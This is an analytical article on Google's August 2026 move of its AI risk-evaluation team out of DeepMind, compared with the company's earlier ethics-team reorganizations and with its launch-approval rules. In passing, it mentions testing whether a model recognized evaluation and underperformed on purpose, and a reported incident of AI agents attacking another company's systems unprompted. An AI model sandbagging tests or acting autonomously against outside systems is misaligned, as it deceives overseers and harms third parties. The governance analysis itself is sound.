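# Google's August 2026 transfer of its AI risk evaluators, compared with earlier reorganizations of safety and ethics teams

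## What Google moved in August 2026 and what stayed

Companies that build large AI models also employ risk evaluators, who test the models for dangerous abilities or harmful effects before or after release. Some test whether a chatbot would help somebody make a weapon, and others study the effects of long conversations on users. A bad result can delay a product or embarrass the company, so where the evaluators sit in the company, who sets their budget and who hears their findings first all matter a good deal. Google, Microsoft, Twitter, OpenAI and Meta have all moved such staff, broken up their teams or dismissed them, and people inside and outside the companies have argued over how the changes affected the work.

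In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the news that Google had decided to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs. DeepMind is the laboratory that builds the Gemini models, and global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. Woo drew on the internal email that announced the change and on discussions on an internal message board.

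Most of what the public knows about the move comes from that one newspaper report. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from a group that defends whistleblowers, and Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, both retell it, so their agreement adds little evidence. A trade-press account, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), dated the change to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganization. Still, nobody disputes that the transfer happened, and Google defended it in a statement to the Journal.

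### The team's work

The team tests Google's models for CBRN risk, the risk that a model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The outline of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a model released in October, suggests what such testing involves. It begins with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system and how. Evaluators then compare the model's abilities with thresholds the company set beforehand. Google calls the serious thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added tracked capability levels in some domains. Fixed sets of test questions come next, followed by tests by outside groups. The testing also includes a check on whether the model recognized it was being tested and did badly on purpose.

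That last check would be hard to run at a distance from the model's developers. If testers suspect a model of holding back, it would help them to see the written reasoning behind its answers and to test a version without its safeguards. The developers control access to both.

Other members of the team study how people interact with chatbots and monitor the psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. A finding here could be awkward for Google in a different way from a weapons result, because it would concern ordinary customers using the product as Google intended. The Gemini app had passed 950 million monthly users by August.

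Helen King leads the team. In February 2026 she was still a vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind. That month, she and Laurie Richardson, who runs trust and safety for all of Google, introduced the company's yearly account of its responsible-AI work in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, was part of global affairs in January 2024, according to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. If it still is, King's team is joining a division that employs testers and enforcement staff as well as lobbyists, and Google's talk of bringing its responsibility teams together has some basis.

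### What stayed in DeepMind

Several groups at DeepMind work on safety, although some headlines gave the impression that Google had moved its only AI safety team. Most of what is known about which groups stayed comes from an anonymous news digest, which is a weak source. According to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, the teams covering model behavior, privacy and security remain in DeepMind.

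Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), the safety post Google published when it released the model on October 13. Dragan came to DeepMind to lead work on safety and alignment, meaning the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, and Popa is a computer security researcher. King did not sign. These are the names one would expect if model behavior and security had stayed with the laboratory, although signatures on a company blog are weak evidence of how the company is organized.

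DIGITIMES reported an internal worry that the transfer would make it harder for the team to spot cybersecurity threats in new models, but it isn't obvious why it would if the security staff stayed behind. "Security" in the digest may mean protecting Google's own models from theft and tampering, while King's people had some part in testing whether a model can hack. Or one of the two summaries may be imprecise. Whether the transfer affected hacking tests matters because hacking was the danger people were thinking about most that week. OpenAI had just published a technical report on an incident in which hundreds of its AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, with no human directing them.

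### The leadership change of August 5

Three weeks earlier, Google had changed the head of DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) that Hassabis would hand over the laboratory's daily running. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery firm. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned King's team.

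The new chief took over under pressure to release products. Pichai told staff that the laboratory had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nolan's title, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), gave a similar picture. Google was also gathering its AI leadership in Mountain View, California. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu had moved there, that some London staff were leaving, and that Google had pledged to spend as much as S$262.5 billion (about US$205 billion) on AI in 2026.

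Senior people were also leaving Google. Jeff Dean, one of its most senior scientists, announced on the same day that he was starting a company with his longtime colleague Sanjay Ghemawat, with Google as a founding investor. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted a since-deleted post in which Peter J. Liu, a former employee, predicted further departures.

The transfer of the AI responsibility team is part of the same integration of DeepMind into Google. Google bought the laboratory in 2014 and for years gave it unusual autonomy. Human-resources and policy functions have reportedly moved to central Google as well. This context supports a fairly mundane explanation, that somebody reviewed which parts of DeepMind duplicated something at headquarters and moved those parts. That explanation isn't wholly reassuring, because it would mean that Google grouped the people who test for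 weapons risk with its corporate functions and left other safety groups with the researchers.

### Google's reason and the staff's objections

In a brief explanation, Google told the Journal that many teams across the company work on AI safety and responsibility, and that by bringing its responsibility teams closer together it was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". King also reportedly gave assurances about the team's focus, access, computing power, staffing and freedom to publish. Daily News also reported that the team would keep the use of DeepMind's machines, which matters because testing a large model takes a lot of computing. But King, who heads the team, doesn't control next year's budget at either division, so her assurances will hold only as long as the managers above her honor them.

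In 2024 Google used closeness to argue for a move in the opposite direction. *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible-AI teams in Google's research division were joining DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Placing some teams with the model builders and others with the policy staff can be consistent, but Google has not publicly explained why this team, whose work includes testing the newest models for weapons risk, now belongs with the policy staff.

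Team members raised objections with managers. They feared that their research would be less independent in global affairs and that they would be less able to spot threats. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing. Blueprint for Free Speech adds that, with less sight of the developers' work, the researchers might no longer know which questions to ask. For example, if developers planned to give a chatbot a longer memory of past conversations, a researcher who knew of the plan could design a study of emotional dependence around it, instead of hearing of it at launch and only being able to study the damage afterwards.

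Some members asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Their requests are good evidence that the worry was sincere, since people don't usually try to leave a team over a minor complaint. It is harder to draw conclusions from the refusal. A company that wanted to weaken the team could have let its best people go, and refusing kept the group's knowledge in one place, at least for now. But it also kept people in jobs they had tried to leave, just when rival companies were hiring. The published accounts give no figure for how many asked to move or how many of the 90 objected.

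Both the objectors and Google have an interest in how the transfer is judged. Some of the resistance may come from the fact that a post in a famous research laboratory carries more prestige than one in a policy division, while Google has an interest in calling any reorganization an improvement.

### Two readings of the move

The case for the transfer is stronger than the reaction to it suggested. If King's team had stayed in DeepMind, the managers who set its budget, priorities and promotions would have reported up to Kavukcuoglu, who is also responsible for releasing Gemini after a run of delays. An evaluator with bad news about a model would have been asking the head of her own organization to miss a deadline. Global affairs has no model to launch, and it has a reason to want bad news early because its staff will have to explain a harmful product to regulators.

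Google's statement to the Journal was about bringing teams together and did not mention shielding evaluators from launch pressure. If the transfer does shield them, that may be a side effect that nobody planned and nobody is responsible for protecting.

Opponents of the move accept that evaluators benefit from some distance but object to where Google has sent them. A division that lobbies governments exists partly to protect the company's public position, so a study showing that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier is a problem for that division even if the study is sound. Without suppressing anything outright, its managers could approve fewer such studies or delay a paper with repeated reviews until interest in it had passed. This is one way the staff's fear about independence could come true, though nobody has reported it happening at Google since the transfer.

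Much of the disagreement is about what "independence" means, since each side could sincerely use the word for something different. Evaluators can be independent of the people who build the model, of the people who defend the company's reputation, or of both. The transfer plausibly makes King's team more independent of the first group and less independent of the second. Moving the team to an office that answered to Alphabet's board would have separated it from both groups, and a critic of the August move could support that.

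The transfer might help or hurt the evaluators' independence, depending on who is pressuring them, but it is difficult to see how leaving the laboratory could improve their access. At best, Google can plausibly promise that their access will not get worse. Google itself reasoned in 2024 that being near the people who build the models has value.

The risk also probably differs between the team's two kinds of work. Google has publicly committed to test for CBRN risk and publishes a chapter on it with a major model, so a policy division would have good reasons to continue that testing, if only to be able to cite it. Studies of chatbots' psychological effects are less protected, so if the new arrangement reduces either kind of work, it will more likely be those studies.

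Outside checks might make the internal arrangement matter less, but they are still patchy. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. When no outsider repeats a test, the result depends heavily on the judgment of the employees who ran the test and on whoever manages them.

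### Since September

As of early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported how the new arrangement works in practice or confirmed that the team moved on schedule.

The nearest thing to evidence is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on October 13, about six weeks after the planned start (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The model's safety report devotes some twelve pages to CBRN risk and about fifteen to harmful manipulation, a subject close to the team's work on users. Both chapters include tests by outside groups. Google therefore did not drop CBRN risk when it moved the people who had been testing for it. But six weeks is a short time, and much of the testing may well have taken place while the team was still in DeepMind.

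The lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the transfer is going well. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that DeepMind employees in London were objecting to a non-disparagement agreement, which bars them from criticizing the company. Many had signed it as a condition of employment, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it. It is unclear whether Google would enforce the agreement or whether a court would let it, but one employee told the Post that the purpose was to intimidate people regardless. The dispute is not specifically about King's team, but some of its members may well have signed the same terms while they worked at DeepMind. Those who did have a reason to keep quiet even if the transfer is going badly.

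### Transfer, dispersal and layoff

In August, Google transferred a whole team, including its leader, to another part of the company. In a dispersal, a company splits a team's members among other teams. They keep their jobs and may keep working on the same subject, but they lose their common agenda and the manager who argued for it. A layoff ends the jobs, and the work ends too unless someone else takes it over.

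The three differ in how they would cause harm, though news coverage tends to treat them all as a company turning away from safety. After a layoff, the loss is immediate and easy to count. After a transfer, the team looks much the same at first, and any harm comes later, when managers don't approve hires and evaluators aren't invited to meetings. A transfer can also become a different kind of change if enough people quit, so the talk of departures at Google is worth watching.

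Five tests make it possible to compare the August transfer with reorganizations at other companies:

- Access to models and builders: can the evaluators use unreleased models and talk to the people making them?
- Independence: can they reach and report an unwelcome finding without harm to their budget or careers?
- Power over release: can they delay or stop a launch, or only advise the people who decide?
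- Staff and computing power: do they have enough of both to do the tests properly and on time?
- Freedom to publish: can they tell the public what they found, including when it reflects badly on the company?

The argument inside Google was mostly about access and independence. In the published accounts, power over release hardly came up, although it may be the test that matters most. None of those accounts describes what part King's team previously had in the release decision, when named people approve, delay or refuse a model's launch. If the team could only advise, the transfer took no veto away from it, but it stood to lose influence with the people who decide.

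## Who tests a model and who can stop its release: the written rules

Google has published enough about its procedures to follow a Gemini model most of the way from training to launch, and to see roughly where King's testers come in. The best example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which first appeared in March 2025, because *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes the steps most fully. Later documents add who approves a launch. All of these documents describe what Google has told the public its staff will do, so they can't show whether staff do it. A rule that test results "inform" a release, for example, would be met once managers had read the results, even if they then launched the model over the testers' objections.

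### Tests that the builders run

During training, the people building a model constantly run development evaluations to find out what to fix. Gemini's builders turn six content policies, which cover areas such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, into automated tests. They also use other Gemini models to attack the new one. The attacking models try to draw out unsafe or unhelpful answers, judging models score the results, and the attacking models use the scores to improve. The failures then go into new tests and training data.

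At this stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro's policy violations fell by 0.9% on English text and rose by 1.8% on prompts with images, compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Staff read the flagged answers and judged nearly all of them to be false alarms or not serious. Such testing is a sensible way to improve a model, but it means the people who build the model also judge its results. A model trained until it passes a known set of prompts may also still fail on slightly different ones.

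The August transfer probably makes no difference to these tests, since they belonged to the builders before it and still do.

### Tests at arm's length

After training, a group outside the model development team runs assurance evaluations to inform the release decision. The development team gets high-level findings but never sees the individual prompts, so it can't train the model to pass. The tests cover the content policies, unfair bias and risks particular to images, audio or video. For child safety, Google's specialists set thresholds that a model has to meet before launch. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had undergone both development and assurance evaluations before its release, though at that point Google had not yet published the model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

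Google doesn't name the group that runs the assurance evaluations. King's team is the obvious candidate, given its work, but several teams at Google test models. One of them, the Content Adversarial Red Team, whose members act as malicious users, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

A team in global affairs is still outside the model development team, so the transfer is consistent with the rule. It may even make the rule easier to keep, because the two groups now probably share no manager below Pichai. But the testers will sometimes need a manager with authority over the builders. If a builder refuses to give them an unreleased version of the model, the dispute may have to go up through two divisions, and the launch date may arrive before anyone can settle it.

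The published rule also sets no minimum for the time, staff or computing power that assurance evaluations get, so a manager who controls the team's budget could halve the number of tests without breaking it. It doesn't guarantee that testers can use a version of the model without its safeguards.

For the next generation, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes manual attacks on the model by specialist teams outside the model development team, and ethics and safety reviews before release. The development team again received only high-level findings. The card doesn't use the term "assurance evaluation", but model cards are short, so the omission may not be meaningful.

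### Comparison with the thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company tests separately for the most dangerous abilities. It is version 3.1 of a document that Google first published in May 2024. Google was evidently using this version at about the time of the transfer, since Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest in July, and the October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a chapter on the tracked capability level for CBRN risk, a lower threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

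Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical capability level to leave a safety margin. Evaluators run what the company calls early warning evaluations to see whether a model crosses that threshold. If it does, staff and outside experts assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the model reaches the critical level, Google has to write a safety case, an argument that outsiders could in principle check, showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A model that reaches no critical level automatically counts as an acceptable risk under the framework, so it matters a good deal who decides that no level has been reached.

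That finding depends on judgment as well as measurement, as hacking tests show. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the 12 hard challenges in one set. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, which met the alert threshold, but in a newer set of 13 challenges it solved none from start to finish. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. That may well have been right, but the two sets of results suggested different conclusions, and someone had to decide how to weigh them.

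Who evaluators report to can't change the fact that a model solved 11 challenges, but it can affect how hard they try to bring out the model's abilities, because that takes computing power, extra tools and many attempts. Evaluators who are short of these will tend to get lower scores, which make a model look safer. In the framework, Google commits only to "seek to apply appropriate" help of this kind. If King's team lost some of its access to DeepMind's machines, its tests could therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

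CBRN risk leaves more room for judgment than hacking does. A model reaches the critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. It reaches the tracked level if it poses a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". The framework doesn't define the difference by a number of deaths or a sum of money. Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro qualitatively and concluded that it produced detailed technical knowledge, but that no Gemini model consistently got a user through the key bottlenecks. Experts making such assessments need to be free to reach the opposite conclusion, so pressure from management matters more here than in a test with a numerical score.

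Before any of this, Google decides whether a model needs a full assessment. It commits to one before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It assesses a later version only if staff judge that the version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier reasoning about risk. Google can also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers. The framework doesn't name the people who decide whether a later version has changed enough. If the developers decide, a team in another division might not learn that the version exists until after the decision. This is a fairly concrete example of the staff's fear of seeing less of the developers' work.

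The framework leaves out most of the team's other subject, the psychological effects of chatbots. Its level for harmful manipulation, which Google labels exploratory, concerns misuse that could lead to large-scale harm. If a study found that long conversations made some customers emotionally dependent, the finding would probably not reach any threshold. The content policies do cover answers that promote suicide, but that is much narrower than a slow change in how somebody lives. The published rules therefore don't require Google to wait for the results of such a study before releasing a model.

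Outside testers are less exposed to Google's internal politics. In a report to the OECD, Google (2025) said that outside groups design their own tests of its frontier models and report the results to the internal team and to governance groups. For Gemini 1.5, some of these testers worked full-time and others one or two days a week. A transfer inside Google can't alter a test that an outsider designed. But someone at Google still chooses the outsiders and decides how long they can test the model, and the published rules don't specify whether that person works for King.

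### Who approves the launch

The clearest statement about who has power over release is one clause in the *Progress Report*, which Google published six months before the transfer. The report states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Products that use a model, such as the Gemini app, go through separate reviews. The AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, only makes recommendations about the long-term effects of very advanced AI.

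Google has apparently not published who sits on the Launch Review forum, who chairs it or what happens when members disagree. The forum belongs to DeepMind, which Kavukcuoglu now runs, so his organization probably makes the final decision. If so, the transfer moved King's team out of the organization that approves releases, and the team's findings now reach the forum from another division.

How findings reach the people who decide could matter a good deal, because the standard for approval leaves room for judgment. Once a model has reached a threshold, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't name this body, but it is presumably the Launch Review forum. The people deciding may consider how well the safeguards work, how wide the release will be, and what rival models can already do. If a competitor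 has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may treat the added risk from its own model as low. Google acknowledges in the framework that these assessments often involve subjective analysis, and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation".

An evaluator who attends the meeting can object that a rival's recklessness is a poor reason to add to the danger. If the evaluator works in another division and has only sent a summary, someone else has to raise that point. A change of reporting line could therefore alter the outcome more easily at this step than at any other, and this is also the step the public can see least.

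The framework contains one point in favor of the transfer. Its three sentences on governance mention "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". Global affairs has housed compliance staff, so King's team may now be closer to people who conduct one of those reviews. If a compliance reviewer can delay a launch, a good working relationship with that reviewer could help the team more than working near the people who build the models. The framework doesn't specify who can escalate a concern or to whom.

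### King's seat on the council

Before the transfer, King co-chaired DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council with the laboratory's chief operating officer, according to DeepMind's website. The council evaluated DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations, according to *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides by the laboratory's head of product policy. For Gemini 2.5, council members gave the developers feedback on early safety assessments, then reviewed the assurance results and informed the release decision. King, who managed the testers, was therefore close to that decision. If her team ran the assurance evaluations, she was also helping to review her own staff's work.

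The council's importance by August 2026 is unclear. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, listed it with an AGI Safety Council and a trust and safety compliance council as bodies that might approve a response plan. Version 3.1 names none of them. The Gemini 3 Pro model card and the *Progress Report*'s account of governance forums also omit the council, although an undated page on Google's public-policy site mentions it in connection with robots. The Launch Review forum may have taken over the council's role in releases, or the council may have continued after Google stopped mentioning it.

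No published document appears to settle what happens to King's seat now that she works for global affairs. She could keep it, which would probably be best for her team because its head would still hear about models early and could argue for its findings in person. DeepMind could give the seat to one of its own managers, or Google could replace the council with a company-wide body. If the council had already lost its part in releases, it matters more whether King or anybody from her team sits on the Launch Review forum.

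Google's published rules give testers no right to see an unreleased model, to use a minimum amount of computing power or to record a dissent. The transfer therefore took away no published right and seems to have broken no published rule. King's assurances to her staff may go further than anything Google has published, but outsiders cannot check them.

### What outside rules require

Three sets of outside rules are relevant to Google's internal safety staff: the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025; SB 53, a California law on the largest AI developers, which took effect in January 2026; and the White House accord of September 29, 2026.

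| | Independence of safety staff | Resources | Reporting lines | Does it bind Google? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, in general terms | Yes: staff, money, information and computing power | In part: a risk executive separate from research and products | Google chose to sign; the law behind the code binds |
| SB 53 | Only by protecting staff who report dangers | No | No | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
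| White House accord | Not in the terms reported so far | Not in the terms reported so far | Not in the terms reported so far | No, the commitments are voluntary |

The EU code goes furthest. Its signatories agree to divide responsibility for large-scale risks among named levels of the organization, from the board down to the working teams. The heads of research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different senior executive supports and monitors the handling of those risks. To benefit from the code's presumption of compliance, a company must choose someone for this role who doesn't also run research or product development. Bank regulators have long insisted on a similar separation.

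By that standard, the transfer looks fairly good, because the head of DeepMind runs both research and products and an executive in global affairs runs neither. This isn't evidence that Google made the move to comply with the code, since its explanation didn't mention the code and it could have met the requirement in other ways. The code also doesn't specifically address pressure from people who want to protect the company's reputation with governments, so it offers little support to critics who object to putting evaluators beside lobbyists. The closest it comes is a general expectation that risk staff have enough independence to make unbiased assessments.

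The code's requirements on resources come close to what King promised her staff. Senior management must ensure that people with risk responsibilities have adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and evaluators must have adequate access to the model. A company must also give the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, a safety framework that describes how it divides these responsibilities. The regulator may therefore know more than the public about the position of King's team. Google's own sentence on the subject, that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", is close to the code's wording and adds no detail.

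Signing the code was voluntary, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would sign. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, is binding. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is unlikely to fine Google merely for moving a team but, unlike the staff, it could ask Google to show that the evaluators still have the access and computing power they need.

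SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. It requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't prescribe what that governance should be, so commitments are enforceable mostly when they are precise. Google's framework has three sentences on governance, which name no team or division, so Google could probably move 90 evaluators without revising it. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Google's framework had said that evaluators work inside DeepMind, the company might have had to explain the August transfer publicly.

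The law does more for individual employees. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. Large developers must also let employees report such dangers anonymously, and must pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Someone testing CBRN risk can therefore bypass unhelpful managers, whichever part of the company those managers are in. These provisions are less useful to a colleague who studies emotional dependence, because the law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees in London may not be able to rely on the law at all.

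The White House accord is the vaguest so far. Reuters reported in early December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls, the most natural place for any rules on independence, budgets or reporting lines, are due by January 31, 2027. This order is awkward because the companies have to set up teams and choose auditors a month before the standards are due.

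Google could probably meet the December deadline by pointing to staff it already has, either King's team in global affairs or the safety groups that stayed in DeepMind. The January standards might be harder to meet. If they require safety staff who don't answer to the people launching products, King's team would qualify, at least formally. If they also require those staff to be separate from the company's lobbyists, Google might have to move the team again.

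## Google's earlier reorganizations of its ethics and safety staff

Google had put people who judge its AI projects into global affairs once before, when it moved its Responsible Innovation team there in 2022. It split that team up in January 2024. Google also regrouped its ethics researchers in 2021, after losing two of their leaders in a public dispute, and moved research teams to DeepMind in 2024. Google itself announced most of these changes. Their effect on the work is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from current and former employees, many of them unnamed.

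### The Responsible Innovation team

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google supplied AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which included a list of applications the company would not pursue. It assigned the Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai founded and led, to decide whether each new project complied with the principles.

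Within six months Google had three levels of review. According to 9to5Google, the team handled daily operations and first assessments and included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. The two higher levels were a group of senior technical experts and a council of senior executives, who took the hardest cases. Google didn't publicly name the members of any of these groups.

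The team formally had the power to stop a project. In an undated description of the process, Google wrote that reviewers decide whether to pursue an application and treat earlier decisions as precedents. But the executive council made decisions that might affect several products, so the team had the final say mainly when less was at stake for the company.

Google counted more than 100 reviews in those first six months. Some of them changed what the company did, VentureBeat reported, citing a blog post by Kent Walker, the head of global affairs. Google modified its research on visual speech recognition, which works out words from lip movements, and held off selling general-purpose facial recognition. The second decision is fairly good evidence that the reviews had some influence, since Amazon was already selling such a product. Still, Google chose which decisions to publicize, and Walker announced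 them four years before the team moved into his division.

### The exits of Gebru and Mitchell

The Ethical AI team, a separate group in Google's research division, mostly published papers on problems such as biased data. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led it. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

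That same week, Google put its responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilize the groups, and the newsletter item *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* linked it to the uproar over the two departures. The researchers had a new manager, but Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's handling of Gebru's case, still ran the research division.

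Staff continued to leave. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the team considered a key ally, resigned on April 6, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Other researchers said they were interviewing elsewhere. A Google spokesman responded that hundreds of people at the company worked on responsible AI.

A year later, the people involved disagreed about whether the changes had helped. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, who had left the team to join Gebru's new research institute, told Tech Brew (2022) that they had seen little progress on most of Google's stated goals. Tulsee Doshi, who worked on responsible AI products at Google, saw more collaboration and "a lot more lines of communication" between teams. Both accounts can be true, because a regrouping can make it easier to build shared tools, which was Doshi's example, without giving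 researchers more freedom to publish papers that are awkward for the company.

Google had also promised to double its AI ethics staff. In *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, Google reported that more than 200 people across the business worked full-time on putting responsible practices into effect. It gave no starting figure for the same group, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise.

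The dispute over Gebru's paper arose among scientists in a research division, with no lobbyist in the reporting line. A research organization has its own reasons to dislike certain findings, especially those about the technology it is counting on for its future. This weakens the assumption, common among critics of the 2026 transfer, that the laboratory is the natural place for independent work.

### Into the compliance office

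Google moved its Responsible Innovation team to the Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022. The company's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* called the move a milestone and said that Google had also expanded the team. It gave the reason for the move as "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". The update doesn't mention global affairs, but WIRED reported in January 2024 that the compliance office was part of global affairs and that staff worried they would end up protecting Google more than the public.

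Google's own documents give the worry some support. In the year of the move, the team revised its risk assessment method, drawing on the compliance office's practices and preparing for coming rules in the United States and Europe. A year later, Google was incorporating its AI reviews into enterprise risk management, the system a company uses to track threats to its business. Such a system can account for lawsuits and fines more easily than for harm to outsiders that costs the company nothing.

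Under the revised method, reviewers still had to consider the size of a harm to people, how likely it was and how often it might happen. They also had to consider the harm of *not* launching a product, such as a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease. That is reasonable, but it gives a product team an extra argument against delay.

Within months of the move, Google was hurrying to release a chatbot, Bard, in response to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database reproduces what appears to be Bloomberg's 2023 account of the release. In February 2023, an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and should not launch, a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, and Google soon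 opened Bard to the public as an "experiment".

Gennai said on the record that the decision wasn't solely hers, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis further up the company. If so, Google roughly followed its 2018 procedure, with executives deciding a case that affected much of the business. The executives may also have been right that the public could tolerate a limited launch with warnings. But the reviewers' objection did not delay the product for long.

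The Bard case casts doubt on the idea that moving evaluators to global affairs, which has no model to launch, will protect them from launch pressure. According to the unnamed employees, the first person to set the finding aside was the reviewers' own manager, not an engineer on the Bard project. The case also doesn't prove that the 2022 move weakened the team, because ChatGPT had alarmed the whole company and reviewers inside the research division would have faced the same pressure. According to 9to5Google's summary, the same Bloomberg report described AI ethics staff generally as "disempowered and demoralized" and under instructions not to get in the way of generative AI tools. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

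### Decisions the reviewers changed

Google had moved much more slowly before Bard. By late 2022, LaMDA, the language model behind Bard's first version, had gone through eleven reviews, and the public could try it only in limited experiments.

The best-documented case is Imagen, a model that makes pictures from text. Reviewers saw that pictures of people could lead to deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, so Google blocked pictures of people even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because rival models allowed them. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that existing software could detect photorealistic ones. That result led Google to allow pictures of people without realistic faces. Google still didn't release Imagen to the public in 2022, because its pictures tended to show lighter-skinned people and to match jobs with Western gender stereotypes.

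This was a good way to settle an argument about safety. The reviewers imposed a limit, the researchers had to produce evidence before Google loosened it, and the unsolved part of the risk remained a reason to wait. It helped that Google had no urgent plan to sell the product.

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* describes how the company weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses that wanted low-cost, high-quality pictures. Google decided to make realistic images of people available, with filters and strict testing. In February 2024, it paused Gemini's generation of images of people after the chatbot produced historically inaccurate ones. Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team only a month earlier, so the split is unlikely to have caused the errors.

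The reviewers still influenced Bard after its launch was no longer in doubt. Testing had found that users might mistake it for a human in some situations, so Google limited its use of personal pronouns and stopped it from implying that it was human. The change is useful, especially for lonely users, but much smaller than a decision not to launch.

### The two moves of 2024

In January 2024 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google was splitting up the team of about 30 people. Gennai had left suddenly, and about 90% of the team was moving to trust and safety. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, a digest of the news, added that the changes had made employees doubt Google's commitment to responsible development.

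Trust and safety also belonged to global affairs, so this move did not bring the reviewers any closer to the lobbyists. But it put them in a group that deals largely with services Google already runs, whereas Gennai's team had assessed whether proposed projects complied with the principles, and sometimes whether Google should pursue them at all. Most of the people stayed together but no longer had their founder or a separate team, so the change falls somewhere between a transfer and a dispersal.

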